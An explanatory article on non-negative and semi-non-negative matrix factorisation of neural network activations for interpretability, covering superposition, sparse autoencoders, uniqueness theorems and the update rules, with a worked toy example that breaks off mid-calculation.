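# Non-negative and semi-non-negative matrix factorisation of neural network activations

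## Neurons, features and the factorisation of activations

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) splits a table of non-negative numbers into a small set of recurring patterns and the amount of each pattern in each column. Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) also handles tables that contain negative numbers, because it lets the patterns have either sign and requires only the amounts to be zero or more. Researchers apply both methods to the numbers that a neural network computes internally, hoping that each pattern will match something a person can name, such as a weekday, a dog's snout or a passage of French. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and how they produce their outputs.

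### Activations as a matrix

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. One common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Many of its neurons sit in MLP layers, short for multi-layer perceptron. Leaving out bias terms, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write such a layer as

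MLP(h) = W_V σ(W_K h) = W_V a

Here h is the token's vector, W_K maps it to a larger number of neurons, σ is the nonlinear function, and a is the list of activations, one per neuron. W_V projects a back down to the size of h. Each neuron corresponds to one column of W_V, and the layer adds that column, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream.

To build the activation matrix A, an analyst runs the network on many inputs and records the layer's activations a on each one as a column. Each row of A shows when one neuron fires, and each column shows the state of the whole layer on one input. In a language model, an input is a single token in its context; in an image network, it is usually one position in the image.

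### Why single neurons are poor units

The simplest way to interpret a layer would be to take each row of A, collect the inputs on which that neuron fires, and name what they have in common. This might work because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions in activation space and may encourage the network to align its concepts with them.

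Some neurons line up with a concept, but many don't. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that, of about 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2, the later model GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203, or under 2%. This makes reading the network neuron by neuron look unpromising, though it isn't a count of polysemantic neurons, since some neurons may have no describable pattern at all and GPT-4 may have missed simple ones.

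Researchers have therefore turned to directions. A direction in activation space is a fixed ratio of neuron activations, such as two parts of neuron 1 to one part of neuron 2. A feature is a direction meant to represent one property of the input, though whether it does so needs testing. Elhage and colleagues found "feature" hard to define and settled for a provisional definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a stricter definition, which requires a feature to predict the presence of a concept and to causally affect how the model expresses it. It also allows features that are curved surfaces or other shapes. A direction newly produced by factorisation has not yet been shown to meet either requirement.

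### Superposition, and mixed neurons without it

A layer of 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which they call superposition. This overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, a readout along any overlapping direction picks up some of it. If features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a few inputs, two overlapping features rarely occur together and interference stays low. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on synthetic data, a ReLU model given dense features represented only as many as it had dimensions. As they made the features sparser, the model began to store extra ones in overlapping directions.

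Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a small example. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each either 0 or 1, and each is on with probability p, independently of the other. The network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder then estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). These estimates are correct unless both features are on, which happens with probability p². In that case the features cancel, h is 0, and the decoder misses both. The decoder recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 95% when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. Whether two features fit into one dimension therefore depends on how often they occur and on the decoder used.

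When there are more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, so superposition implies polysemantic neurons. However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues start with two features, each represented by one neuron, and rotate the pair of feature directions by 45°. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions remain orthogonal, and reversing the rotation recovers the original code exactly.

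Bricken and colleagues give a different example, with one neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training to predict the next token therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though there is no superposition.

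Whether a layer is in superposition affects the choice of method. A dictionary smaller than the layer could in principle contain every feature if the features are merely rotated and fewer than the neurons, but it is too small if the layer is in superposition. Whether factorisation can still recover any true features in that case is a separate question. Superposition in large language models is unsettled, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, partly because the methods for undoing it can return interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

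### Rebuilding A from a few patterns

Matrix factorisation looks for features by finding a few patterns from which one can rebuild A. The analyst chooses a number k, the rank, and an algorithm searches for two matrices such that

A ≈ ZY

Z is the dictionary, and each of its k columns is a feature, written as a pattern over neurons. Y holds the coefficients, with one row per feature and one column per input, and each entry is the amount of that feature in that input's activations. For a single input with activations a, the formula becomes a ≈ y₁z₁ + … + y_k z_k. The usual measure of error is the sum of squared differences between the entries of A and those of ZY, written ‖A − ZY‖².

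The table shows an example factorisation with invented numbers for three neurons, two features and four short phrases in place of tokens. Z is at the lower left, Y at the upper right, and their product A at the lower right.

| | Weekday feature | City feature | "Tuesday" | "Paris" | "Tuesdays in Paris" | "Tuesday or Friday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of weekday | | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
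| Amount of city | | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

For "Tuesdays in Paris", neuron 1 has activation 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to both weekdays and Paris. Neuron 2 goes up for weekdays and down for Paris. Z has a separate column for each of these two features. The columns are at right angles (2 × 1 + 1 × −2 + 0 × 3 = 0), so this is another example of a polysemantic neuron without superposition. Real activations never factor exactly, so the formula uses ≈.

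### One problem, five sets of constraints

Many pairs of Z and Y rebuild A equally well, so a method has to constrain them. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recast the methods then used to find concepts in image networks as versions of this factorisation problem. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, listed the constraints for k-means, principal component analysis (PCA), NMF and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan presented in *Convex and semi-nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2010) for data of mixed sign, is another such method.

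| Method | Dictionary Z | Coefficients Y | Features in use per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Either sign | A single 1 in each column, otherwise 0 | Exactly one |
| PCA | Columns of length one, at right angles (ZᵀZ = I) | Either sign | Nearly all |
| NMF | No negative entries | No negative entries | A moderate number |
| Semi-NMF | Either sign | No negative entries | Not fixed; an extra penalty can lower it |
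| SAE (standard form) | Either sign, usually columns of length one | Output of a learned encoder, no negative entries | Few, because of a penalty or a cap |

These constraints lead to different answers on the toy matrix. k-means with two clusters puts "Tuesdays in Paris" in the same cluster as "Paris" and loses the weekday. PCA without mean subtraction rebuilds A exactly from two directions, but neither has an obvious name. The first is a nearly equal blend of weekday and city, and the second is roughly weekday minus city, so "Paris" contains a negative amount of it. NMF can't reproduce A because two of its entries, −2 and −1, are negative. Semi-NMF can return the weekday and city columns, although other pairs would fit just as well.

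### Sparse autoencoders as a close relative of semi-NMF

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, it has an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

Here x is one column of A and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild it. The list f(x), often called the code, gives the amount of each feature, and b_e and b_d are constant offsets. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following quantity small on average over a large sample of activations:

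‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature activation, weighted by a factor λ that the analyst sets, and so pushes most entries of the code to zero. Barez and colleagues explain that the penalty uses total activation rather than the number of active features because that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot reduce it. They also explain that the columns of W_d usually have length one because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its codes and enlarging its dictionary to match. Other designs replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active features. The SAE in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), for instance, applies a ReLU and then keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

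Ignoring the offsets, this is a factorisation of A, with the columns of W_d as the dictionary Z and the codes as the columns of Y. The ReLU keeps Y non-negative, while W_d can have entries of either sign, as in semi-NMF. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the same constraints to get positive, sparse scores like those of NMF. It trains an autoencoder with a ReLU on the codes and leaves the dictionary unconstrained.

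SAEs and semi-NMF differ mainly in the encoder. An SAE finds the code for a new input with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Semi-NMF has no encoder, so the analyst has to search for the non-negative amounts y that minimise ‖x − Zy‖². *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) does this with an added sparsity penalty. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) treats the repeated steps of such a search as an encoder with many layers, which makes it more powerful than an SAE's encoder at recovering features. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker encoder partly because an iterative search might recover features that the network itself cannot.

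They also wanted a method that could handle a lot of data. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Shafran and colleagues used semi-NMF with 100 to 400 features, fewer than the number of neurons in the layers they studied. They imposed sparsity by limiting how many neurons each feature may involve, whereas an SAE limits how many features each token may use.

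*AbsTopK* (2025) objects to non-negative codes, arguing that many concepts are two-sided, such as positive and negative sentiment, and that a non-negative code has to split each one into two features or lose one side. This objection applies to semi-NMF as much as to SAEs. *AbsTopK* proposes an SAE with signed codes instead. When *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried this on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, reconstruction was worse than with the usual non-negative codes. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain why this disagrees with earlier results, so it is still unclear whether signed codes improve reconstruction.

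The benefit of the sign constraints is therefore unclear. They may make the patterns easier to interpret or narrow the set of possible factorisations, but they may also split concepts that belong together. Standard NMF also requires that A have no negative entries. ReLU activations meet this requirement, but Shafran and colleagues note that MLP activations in language models often take both signs, and it is unclear how much of the original case for NMF applies to them.

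The features may be the network's own or only a convenient way to rebuild its activations. Shi and colleagues argue that separate evidence is needed to show that a method has recovered the directions that generated the data and that intervening on a direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. They cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. A good score on such an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the SAE's directions.

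## What the sign constraints determine

Most arguments for non-negativity depend on constraining both Z and Y, as NMF does. These constraints encourage features to be parts of the data, and under some conditions they allow only one factorisation. Semi-NMF constrains only Y, which hardly affects how well the factorisation fits and leaves infinitely many equally good fits.

### Parts that can only add

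Suppose neuron i has activation 0 on input j. In an exact factorisation, this zero is a sum of k terms, each the weight of neuron i in one feature times the amount of that feature in input j. In NMF no term can be negative, so the terms can't cancel and must all be zero. So a feature can contain only neurons that are active on every input that uses it. For example, if A holds the count of each word (row) in each article (column), a feature that contains "copper" can't help to rebuild an article that never mentions copper. An approximate factorisation can break this rule, but doing so adds to the error.

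The argument relies on zeros in A. If every neuron were active on every input, it would rule out nothing.

Lee and Seung argued in 1999 that NMF learns the parts of objects, using 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. They treated pixels as rows and photographs as columns, and compared vector quantisation, PCA and NMF with 49 features each. Vector quantisation, like k-means, uses one feature per face, so its features were whole faces. PCA's features were also whole faces, some of them distorted. They were hard to interpret because PCA rebuilds a face by adding some features and subtracting others, with a lot of cancellation. NMF's features were mouths, noses and other parts of faces, in several positions and shapes, and each face used only some of them.

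Lee and Seung also ran NMF on encyclopedia articles, with 200 features. The word "lead" appeared strongly in two of them, once alongside "metal", "copper" and "steel" and once alongside "person", "rules" and "law". Separating the two senses in this way is close to what one would want for a polysemantic neuron.

NMF doesn't always find parts, though. In *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, Hoyer reproduced the result on Lee and Seung's faces, but when NMF was run on the ORL faces, the features covered the whole face. Another group had already seen this and attributed it mainly to the ORL photographs being less carefully aligned. Hoyer also describes NMF failing on patches of natural scenes, where it gave round blobs instead of the oriented edges that image researchers expect. Lee and Seung had warned that non-negativity might not be enough to find parts when objects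 are seen from very different viewpoints.

### A cone around the data

Geometry makes it easier to see why the method works on some data and not on other data. Each column of A is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The points that k features can rebuild with non-negative amounts form a cone with its tip at the origin and the features as its edges. With two features the cone is a flat wedge, and with three it is an infinite three-sided pyramid.

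An exact NMF is a cone with k edges that contains all the data and stays inside the non-negative region, where every neuron's activation is zero or more. Semi-NMF drops the requirement to stay inside that region. Donoho and Stodden used this picture of NMF in 2003 to ask when it has a single answer, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*

If a cone contains the data, so does any wider cone around it. Donoho and Stodden therefore conclude that non-negative coefficients alone are not enough to make the factorisation well defined. They were explaining why non-negative basis vectors are also needed in NMF, but the conclusion applies to semi-NMF because it drops that constraint.

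In NMF the boundary of the non-negative region limits how wide the cone can get. This can make the factorisation unique only if the data reach the boundary, where at least one neuron's activation is zero, so uniqueness, like the argument about parts, depends on zeros. If every neuron has some minimum positive activation on every input, there is a gap between the data and the boundary, and the edges of the cone can move within it. Donoho and Stodden's example starts with a cone that fills the whole non-negative region and has the neuron axes as its edges. Tilting every edge slightly towards the central diagonal gives a narrower cone that still contains the data.

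### Different features, same error

The algebraic version of this problem is short. For any invertible k × k matrix M,

ZY = (ZM⁻¹)(MY)

Both sides have the same product, and therefore the same error, but different features and coefficients. De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert (2020) make this point about multi-layer factorisations in *Deep Matrix Factorizations*, and add that the new factorisation will most likely have a rather different interpretation.

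Some choices of M are harmless because they only reorder the features or rescale them, for example by doubling a feature and halving its coefficients. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) defines a factorisation as identifiable when reordering and rescaling are the only changes possible. NMF allows M only if ZM⁻¹ and MY both have no negative entries, whereas semi-NMF requires this only of MY.

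Take two features over three neurons, z₁ = (1, 1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 1, 1), and let M have rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 1). The first feature stays as it is, and the second becomes

z₂′ = z₂ − 0.5 z₁ = (−0.5, 0.5, 1)

To compensate, each input's amount of the first feature increases by half its amount of the second feature. The table shows this for three inputs.

| Input | Activations | Amounts of z₁ and z₂ | Amounts of z₁ and z₂′ |
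|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Second feature only | (0, 1, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Mixture | (1, 3, 2) | 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

Both descriptions reconstruct all three inputs exactly, but the new one uses half a unit of z₁ for the middle input, which the old one did not. That half unit would activate neuron 1, which is inactive on this input, but the −0.5 in z₂′ cancels it. If z₁ stood for weekdays and z₂ for cities, semi-NMF could represent a phrase about Paris as partly about a weekday, with no increase in error. NMF forbids z₂′ because it has a negative entry.

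In semi-NMF, z₂ − t z₁ is valid for any positive t, not just t = 0.5. More generally, any invertible M with no negative entries gives another valid semi-NMF, whatever the data.

Moving the second feature the other way, to z₂ + s z₁ with s positive, introduces no negative entries, so the feature itself satisfies NMF's constraints. But the middle input contains no z₁, so rebuilding it from the new feature would require a coefficient of −s on z₁, which NMF does not allow. Without that input in the data, any s up to 0.5 would be allowed. At s = 0.5 the second feature is (0.5, 1.5, 1), and two units of it rebuild the mixture with no z₁. NMF therefore has only one solution for these three inputs, but would have many if the middle input were removed.

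### When NMF has only one answer

The example is unusually favourable because each feature has an input that uses only that feature and a neuron that belongs only to it (neuron 1 for z₁ and neuron 3 for z₂). Y is called separable if every feature has such an input, and Z is called separable if every feature has such a neuron.

Donoho and Stodden's uniqueness theorem concerns images composed of several parts, each of which can appear in several positions. It assumes that Z is separable, meaning that each part in each position has its own pixel, which is on exactly when that part is in that position. It also assumes that the data include every combination of positions. Under these assumptions, NMF with one feature for each part in each position has only one exact solution, apart from reordering and rescaling.

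The full set of combinations matters because each feature is then absent from many images. These images lie on a face of the cone, and there are enough of them to determine that face. To test the theorem, Donoho and Stodden built Swimmer, a set of 256 images of a stick figure whose four limbs can each take four positions. Each limb position is therefore missing from 192 of the images. Lee and Seung's published code recovered all 16 limb positions.

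Several of the recovered features also contained a faint copy of the figure's torso, which appears in every image and so violates the theorem's conditions. Each limb is always in exactly one of its four positions, so a factorisation can attach the torso to all four positions of one limb, or divide it among the limbs, and still reconstruct every image exactly. Any activation pattern present on every input could spread across features in the same way.

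Few real data sets are as complete as Swimmer. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes separability of both factors as a strong condition that most data sets don't satisfy. In a language model, a separable Y would mean that every feature has some token whose activations contain only that feature, which seems unlikely.

Later theorems use a weaker condition, under which a factor must be "sufficiently scattered". The case of three features is easy to draw. Rescale each input's coefficients to add up to one, and plot the input in a triangle whose corners stand for the three pure features. Separability requires an input at every corner. The weaker condition requires that the region spanned by the inputs contain the circle that just touches the triangle's three sides. For k features, the cone spanned by the columns of Y must contain every non-negative vector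 y with

y₁ + … + y_k ≥ √(k − 1) · √(y₁² + … + y_k²)

along with a mild second condition that deals with borderline cases.

Each side of the triangle must still have some inputs on it, so each feature must be absent from some inputs. But no input has to use only one feature, as *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains.

For example, six inputs could mix three features in the proportions 3:1:0, with one input for each ordering of the features. The largest share of any feature is then 3/4. The circle only reaches a share of 2/3, so it fits inside the region and Y is sufficiently scattered. With proportions of 3:2:0, the largest share would be 3/5, so part of the circle would lie outside the region and the condition would fail.

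By the theorem as given in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), an exact NMF is unique up to order and scale if the neurons' weights in Z and the inputs' coefficients in Y are both sufficiently scattered and k equals the rank of A (the smallest number of directions, with amounts of either sign, that rebuild A exactly). *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) notes that with only two features, sufficient scattering is equivalent to separability, so it is no easier to satisfy. This fits the example above, where the factorisation stopped being unique after losing one pure input.

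These theorems give a reason to expect NMF to do better when each feature is often completely absent and leaves many neurons untouched, but they don't guarantee results for neural networks. They concern exact factorisations, while analysts usually choose a k far too small to rebuild A exactly. They also don't cover dictionaries with more features than neurons, since the rank of A can't exceed the number of neurons. And an analyst who doesn't know the true features can't check in advance how scattered they are.

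### How little non-negative coefficients cost

None of this applies to semi-NMF, whose cone has no outer boundary. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) showed that requiring non-negative coefficients restricts the fit very little. The requirement therefore does little to make the features informative.

Gillis and Kumar proved that the best semi-NMF with k features has an error no larger than that of the best unconstrained approximation with k − 1 directions. An unconstrained approximation allows either sign in both matrices. The truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which amounts to PCA without subtracting the mean, gives the best one. At k = 100, the sign constraint therefore increases the error by no more than going from 100 unconstrained directions to 99 would.

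The proof starts with k − 1 directions and coefficients of any sign, and adds one more feature equal to minus the sum of the others. The k features then sum to zero, so raising all of an input's coefficients by the same amount leaves the input unchanged, and a large enough increase makes them all non-negative. The same extra feature works for every input in the data. With two directions d₁ and d₂, for example, the extra feature is −d₁ − d₂. The input 2d₁ − 3d₂ has coefficients 2, −3 and 0, and adding 3 to each gives 5, 0 and 3. These rebuild the same input, since 5d₁ + 3(−d₁ − d₂) = 2d₁ − 3d₂.

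Often even that feature is unnecessary. Gillis and Kumar proved that an exact semi-NMF needs no more features than the rank of A if all the non-zero columns of A lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin (a hyperplane, in higher dimensions). Otherwise, it needs exactly one more. The columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) surround the origin, so they need three features although they are two-dimensional. The toy matrix of weekdays and cities meets the condition despite its two negative entries. Its columns sum to 3, 2, 5 and 6, so they all lie on the positive side of the plane where activations sum to zero.

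Non-negative data always pass this test. For approximate factorisations, the test applies to the columns of the best unconstrained approximation. Gillis and Kumar proved that these columns pass when A is non-negative and its inputs don't split into groups with no active neurons in common, which covers most non-negative data met in practice. Semi-NMF then has the same error as the SVD, and its factors can be computed by transforming the SVD's output. For such data, they write, "it is not clear what semi-NMF brings to the table". By this argument, plain semi-NMF would usually fit ReLU activations exactly as well as PCA without mean subtraction.

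The transformed solution also shows that a good fit implies little about interpretability. Gillis and Kumar's construction usually produces a Y with a single zero in each row, so every feature is active on all inputs but one. This semi-NMF is optimal, but its features are active on too many inputs to be labelled usefully.

Their experiments on real data agree with the theory. On Lee and Seung's faces, again with 49 features, a start based on the SVD matched the unconstrained error. After 100 rounds of optimisation, random starts ended 1.6% above it on average, and starts from k-means clusters ended 6.0% above. Two other data sets, Ionosphere and Waveform, contain numbers of both signs. Gillis and Kumar factorised each with 3, 5 and 10 features, and random starts finished within 0.5% of the unconstrained error on average in all six cases. These data sets have 34 and 22 rows, far fewer than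 the number of neurons in a modern MLP layer, but the bound of one extra feature holds at any size.

Gillis and Kumar proved, however, that finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard for data of mixed sign, even with a single feature, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With one feature, the task is to choose a non-negative weight vector of fixed length, with one weight per input, that makes the weighted sum of the inputs' activations as long as possible. If A is non-negative, the best unconstrained weights are non-negative too, and the SVD finds them. If A has mixed signs, inputs can cancel one another, and the hard part is deciding which to leave out. The bound on the error still holds, so the improvement that is hard to find is at most what one more SVD feature would give.

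In rare cases, no best solution exists. Gillis and Kumar's example has columns (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), with k = 2. The features (1, δ) and (−1, δ), where δ is a small positive number, each rebuild one of the first two columns with an error of δ. Adding 1/(2δ) units of each rebuilds the third column exactly. As δ shrinks, the error approaches zero without reaching it, the features become almost exact opposites, and the amounts needed for the third column grow without limit. When δ is 0.01, that column consists of 50 units of each feature, nearly all of which cancel. Gillis and Kumar consider such cases unlikely in practice, but this one shows that non-negative coefficients don't prevent the cancellation that made PCA's faces hard to read.

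### Choosing among equally good fits

If semi-NMF features turn out to be interpretable, the sign constraint on Y can only partly explain why. Something else must select them from all the features that fit the activations equally well.

One candidate is sparsity, which Gillis and Kumar recommend requiring of Y. In the worked example, it selects the original features. Describing an input with only z₂ takes one of the original features but two of the new ones, so a preference for few features per input favours z₂. A preference for few neurons per feature also favours z₂, because it involves two neurons and z₂′ involves all three.

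The two preferences can also conflict. Hoyer scored sparseness from 0 (all entries equal in size) to 1 (a single non-zero entry) and fixed the score for one matrix at a time. On Lee and Seung's faces, a score of 0.8 for the features gave local parts, much like ordinary NMF. The same score for the coefficients gave whole faces like those of vector quantisation, since each feature in use had to account for more of the image. On the ORL faces, raising the features' score from 0.5 to 0.75 changed the features from whole faces to parts. On the patches of natural scenes, sparse coefficients helped instead, replacing the blobs with oriented edges and lines.

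Sparsity can also change which combinations are learned as separate features. *Non-negative sparse coding* describes a simulation whose known features included double bars. When two single bars add up to a double bar, non-negativity alone gives no reason to learn the double bar, but a penalty on the coefficients does, because one feature then replaces two.

Hoyer thinks the choice has to come from knowledge of the subject. A doctor might assume that each disease is rare but causes many symptoms, which calls for sparse coefficients and unrestricted features. SAEs are based on the equivalent assumption about activations, while Shafran and colleagues' limit on neurons per feature is closer to assuming that each disease has few symptoms. The results on faces suggest that this choice could decide whether an analyst sees parts or wholes, even with the same data and number of features.

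An algorithm that improves Z and Y step by step may also stop at different solutions depending on where it starts. Ding and colleagues started from k-means clusters, so each feature was initially the average of a group of similar inputs. Gillis and Kumar compared starting points only by error, so their results don't show which one gives the most interpretable features. Because so many solutions have equal error, two runs could fit A almost equally well but produce different features.

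## How the factors are computed

No known formula gives the best Z and Y directly. De Handschutter and colleagues note that NMF is NP-hard, and that semi-NMF is too when the data has mixed signs. The difficulty comes from looking for both matrices at once. With one fixed, finding the other is a convex problem, which means that any local minimum of the error is also a global minimum. The usual algorithms therefore alternate, improving Y with Z fixed and then Z with Y fixed, until the error stops falling. The error is not convex in both matrices together, so the result can depend on the starting point.

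### Multiplicative updates for NMF

Ordinary gradient descent would move each coefficient a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With Z fixed, the slope of ½‖A − ZY‖² with respect to Y is ZᵀZY − ZᵀA, so a step of size η is

Y ← Y + η(ZᵀA − ZᵀZY)

A step like this can push a small coefficient below zero, and the analyst has to pick a suitable η. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, solve both problems by giving each coefficient its own step size, namely its current value divided by the matching entry of ZᵀZY. The old value of Y then cancels out of the sum, leaving a multiplication. The same argument works for Z:

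Y ← Y ⊙ (ZᵀA) / (ZᵀZY)

Z ← Z ⊙ (AYᵀ) / (ZYYᵀ)

Here ⊙ and the division work entry by entry. ZᵀA measures how well each feature matches each input, and ZᵀZY measures how well it matches the current reconstruction of that input. Suppose a coefficient is 2, and its feature scores 6 against the input and 8 against the reconstruction. The reconstruction contains too much of the feature, so the coefficient falls to 2 × 6/8 = 1.5. In NMF none of these matrices has a negative entry, so the update multiplies two non-negative numbers and the coefficient stays non-negative.

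The step sizes aren't small, so it isn't obvious that the error goes down. Lee and Seung's proof uses an auxiliary function. For the current coefficients y′ of one input, they construct a simpler function G(y, y′) that equals the error at y = y′ and is never below it anywhere else. The multiplicative update moves to the lowest point of G, and therefore

error(new y) ≤ G(new y, y′) ≤ G(y′, y′) = error(y′)

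Lee and Seung conclude from this that the updates find at least a local optimum. But a coefficient of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the data, so the updates can fail to reach one. For example, suppose the input equals the second of the earlier features, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If the second coefficient starts at zero, the updates settle on half a unit of the first feature, with an error of 1.5, even though one unit of the second would rebuild the input perfectly. Starting from strictly positive numbers avoids this particular problem.

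Lee and Seung recommend the rules as a compromise between speed and ease of programming, and accept that other algorithms may finish sooner.

### The two updates of semi-NMF

In semi-NMF the features can have either sign, so the Z update is ordinary least squares. Setting the gradient of the error with respect to Z to zero gives ZYYᵀ = AYᵀ, and therefore Z = AYᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹. This Z minimises the error for the current Y in a single step, and computing it requires inverting only a k × k matrix.

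The inverse doesn't exist if, for example, two features occur in the same proportion on every input. Ding and colleagues then use a pseudoinverse, a substitute that every matrix has. Shafran and colleagues instead add a small constant λ along the diagonal (I is the identity matrix):

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This Z minimises ‖A − ZY‖² + λ‖Z‖², so it slightly favours small features. The step can't increase that sum, but it can slightly increase the error ‖A − ZY‖².

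Y needs a new rule, because ZᵀA and ZᵀZ may now have negative entries and Lee and Seung's ratio could turn negative. Ding and colleagues split each matrix X into two non-negative parts. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, while [X]₋ keeps the sizes of the negative entries, so that X = [X]₊ − [X]₋. The update is

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

A coefficient with current value y′ has a non-negative entry q in the numerator and a non-negative entry p in the denominator. The slope of the error at y′ is 2(p − q), so the coefficient should grow when q is larger than p and shrink when p is larger.

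How far it should move comes from another auxiliary function. The coefficients interact in the error, since the effect of changing one depends on the others. Ding and colleagues replace each term of the error with a bound in which every coefficient appears separately, using squares for the terms that add to the error and logarithms for those that subtract from it. For a single coefficient the bound comes to

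G(y) = p y²/y′ − 2q y′ log y + constant

Its slope is 2py/y′ − 2qy′/y, which is zero at y = y′√(q/p), and this value is the update. If A and Z have no negative entries, the multiplier √(q/p) is the square root of Lee and Seung's, so the steps are smaller. For example, this rule doubles a coefficient that theirs would quadruple.

Without λ, neither step can raise the error. When the updates stop changing Y, every coefficient is either zero or at a point where the error's slope is zero. As in NMF, this doesn't guarantee that the KKT conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints, are met, because they also require that raising a zero coefficient would not reduce the error. Ding and colleagues nevertheless treat the conditions as satisfied. They claim convergence only to a local minimum, which may not be the best one.

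One can check how much this matters in a given case by comparing the error with the SVD's, since no semi-NMF with k features can have a smaller error than the SVD with k directions. On a matrix with five rows and seven columns, Ding and colleagues got a residual of 0.27944 with two semi-NMF features, against 0.27940 for the SVD, so the algorithm could have reduced the error by at most 0.00004. This comparison doesn't show which of the many equally good solutions the algorithm reached.

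The multiplicative rule also does little to make Y sparse. It can shrink a coefficient towards zero over many steps, but no step sets one to exactly zero. Ding and colleagues ran semi-NMF on seven data sets and counted a coefficient as zero if it was below a thousandth of its feature's average. By this measure, between 82% and 99.9% of the coefficients were non-zero.

### One iteration by hand

The toy matrix of weekdays and cities is small enough that a reader can follow both updates on it. Its four columns are "Tuesday" (2, 1, 0), "Paris" (1, −2, 3), "Tuesdays in Paris" (3, −1, 3) and "Tuesday or Friday" (4, 2, 0).

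Ding and colleagues initialise the coefficients with k-means. They give each input a 1 for its own cluster and a 0 for the others, then add 0.2 to every entry. In this example, k-means puts "Tuesdays in Paris" in the same cluster as "Paris". Without the added 0.2, the phrase's weekday coefficient would start at zero and stay there, because the updates only multiply it.

With λ = 0, the first Z update gives the features

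z₁ = (2.29, 1.5, −0.43) and z₂ = (1.29, −1.5, 2.57)

At this point ZY reconstructs each phrase as the average of its cluster, so its squared error of 5.0 is no lower than that of k-means.

Next comes the Y update. It needs the products of the features with one another, z₁·z₁ = 7.66 and z₁·z₂ = −0.413, and the product of each feature with each phrase. For "Tuesdays in Paris", z₁·a is 4.07. This is positive, so it goes in the numerator, along with 0.413 times the current amount of z₂:

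0.2 × √( (4.07 + 0.413 × 1.2) / (7.66 × 0.2) ) = 0.2 × √(4.57/1.53) ≈ 0.35

For "Paris", z₁·a is −2, so its size goes in the denominator instead:

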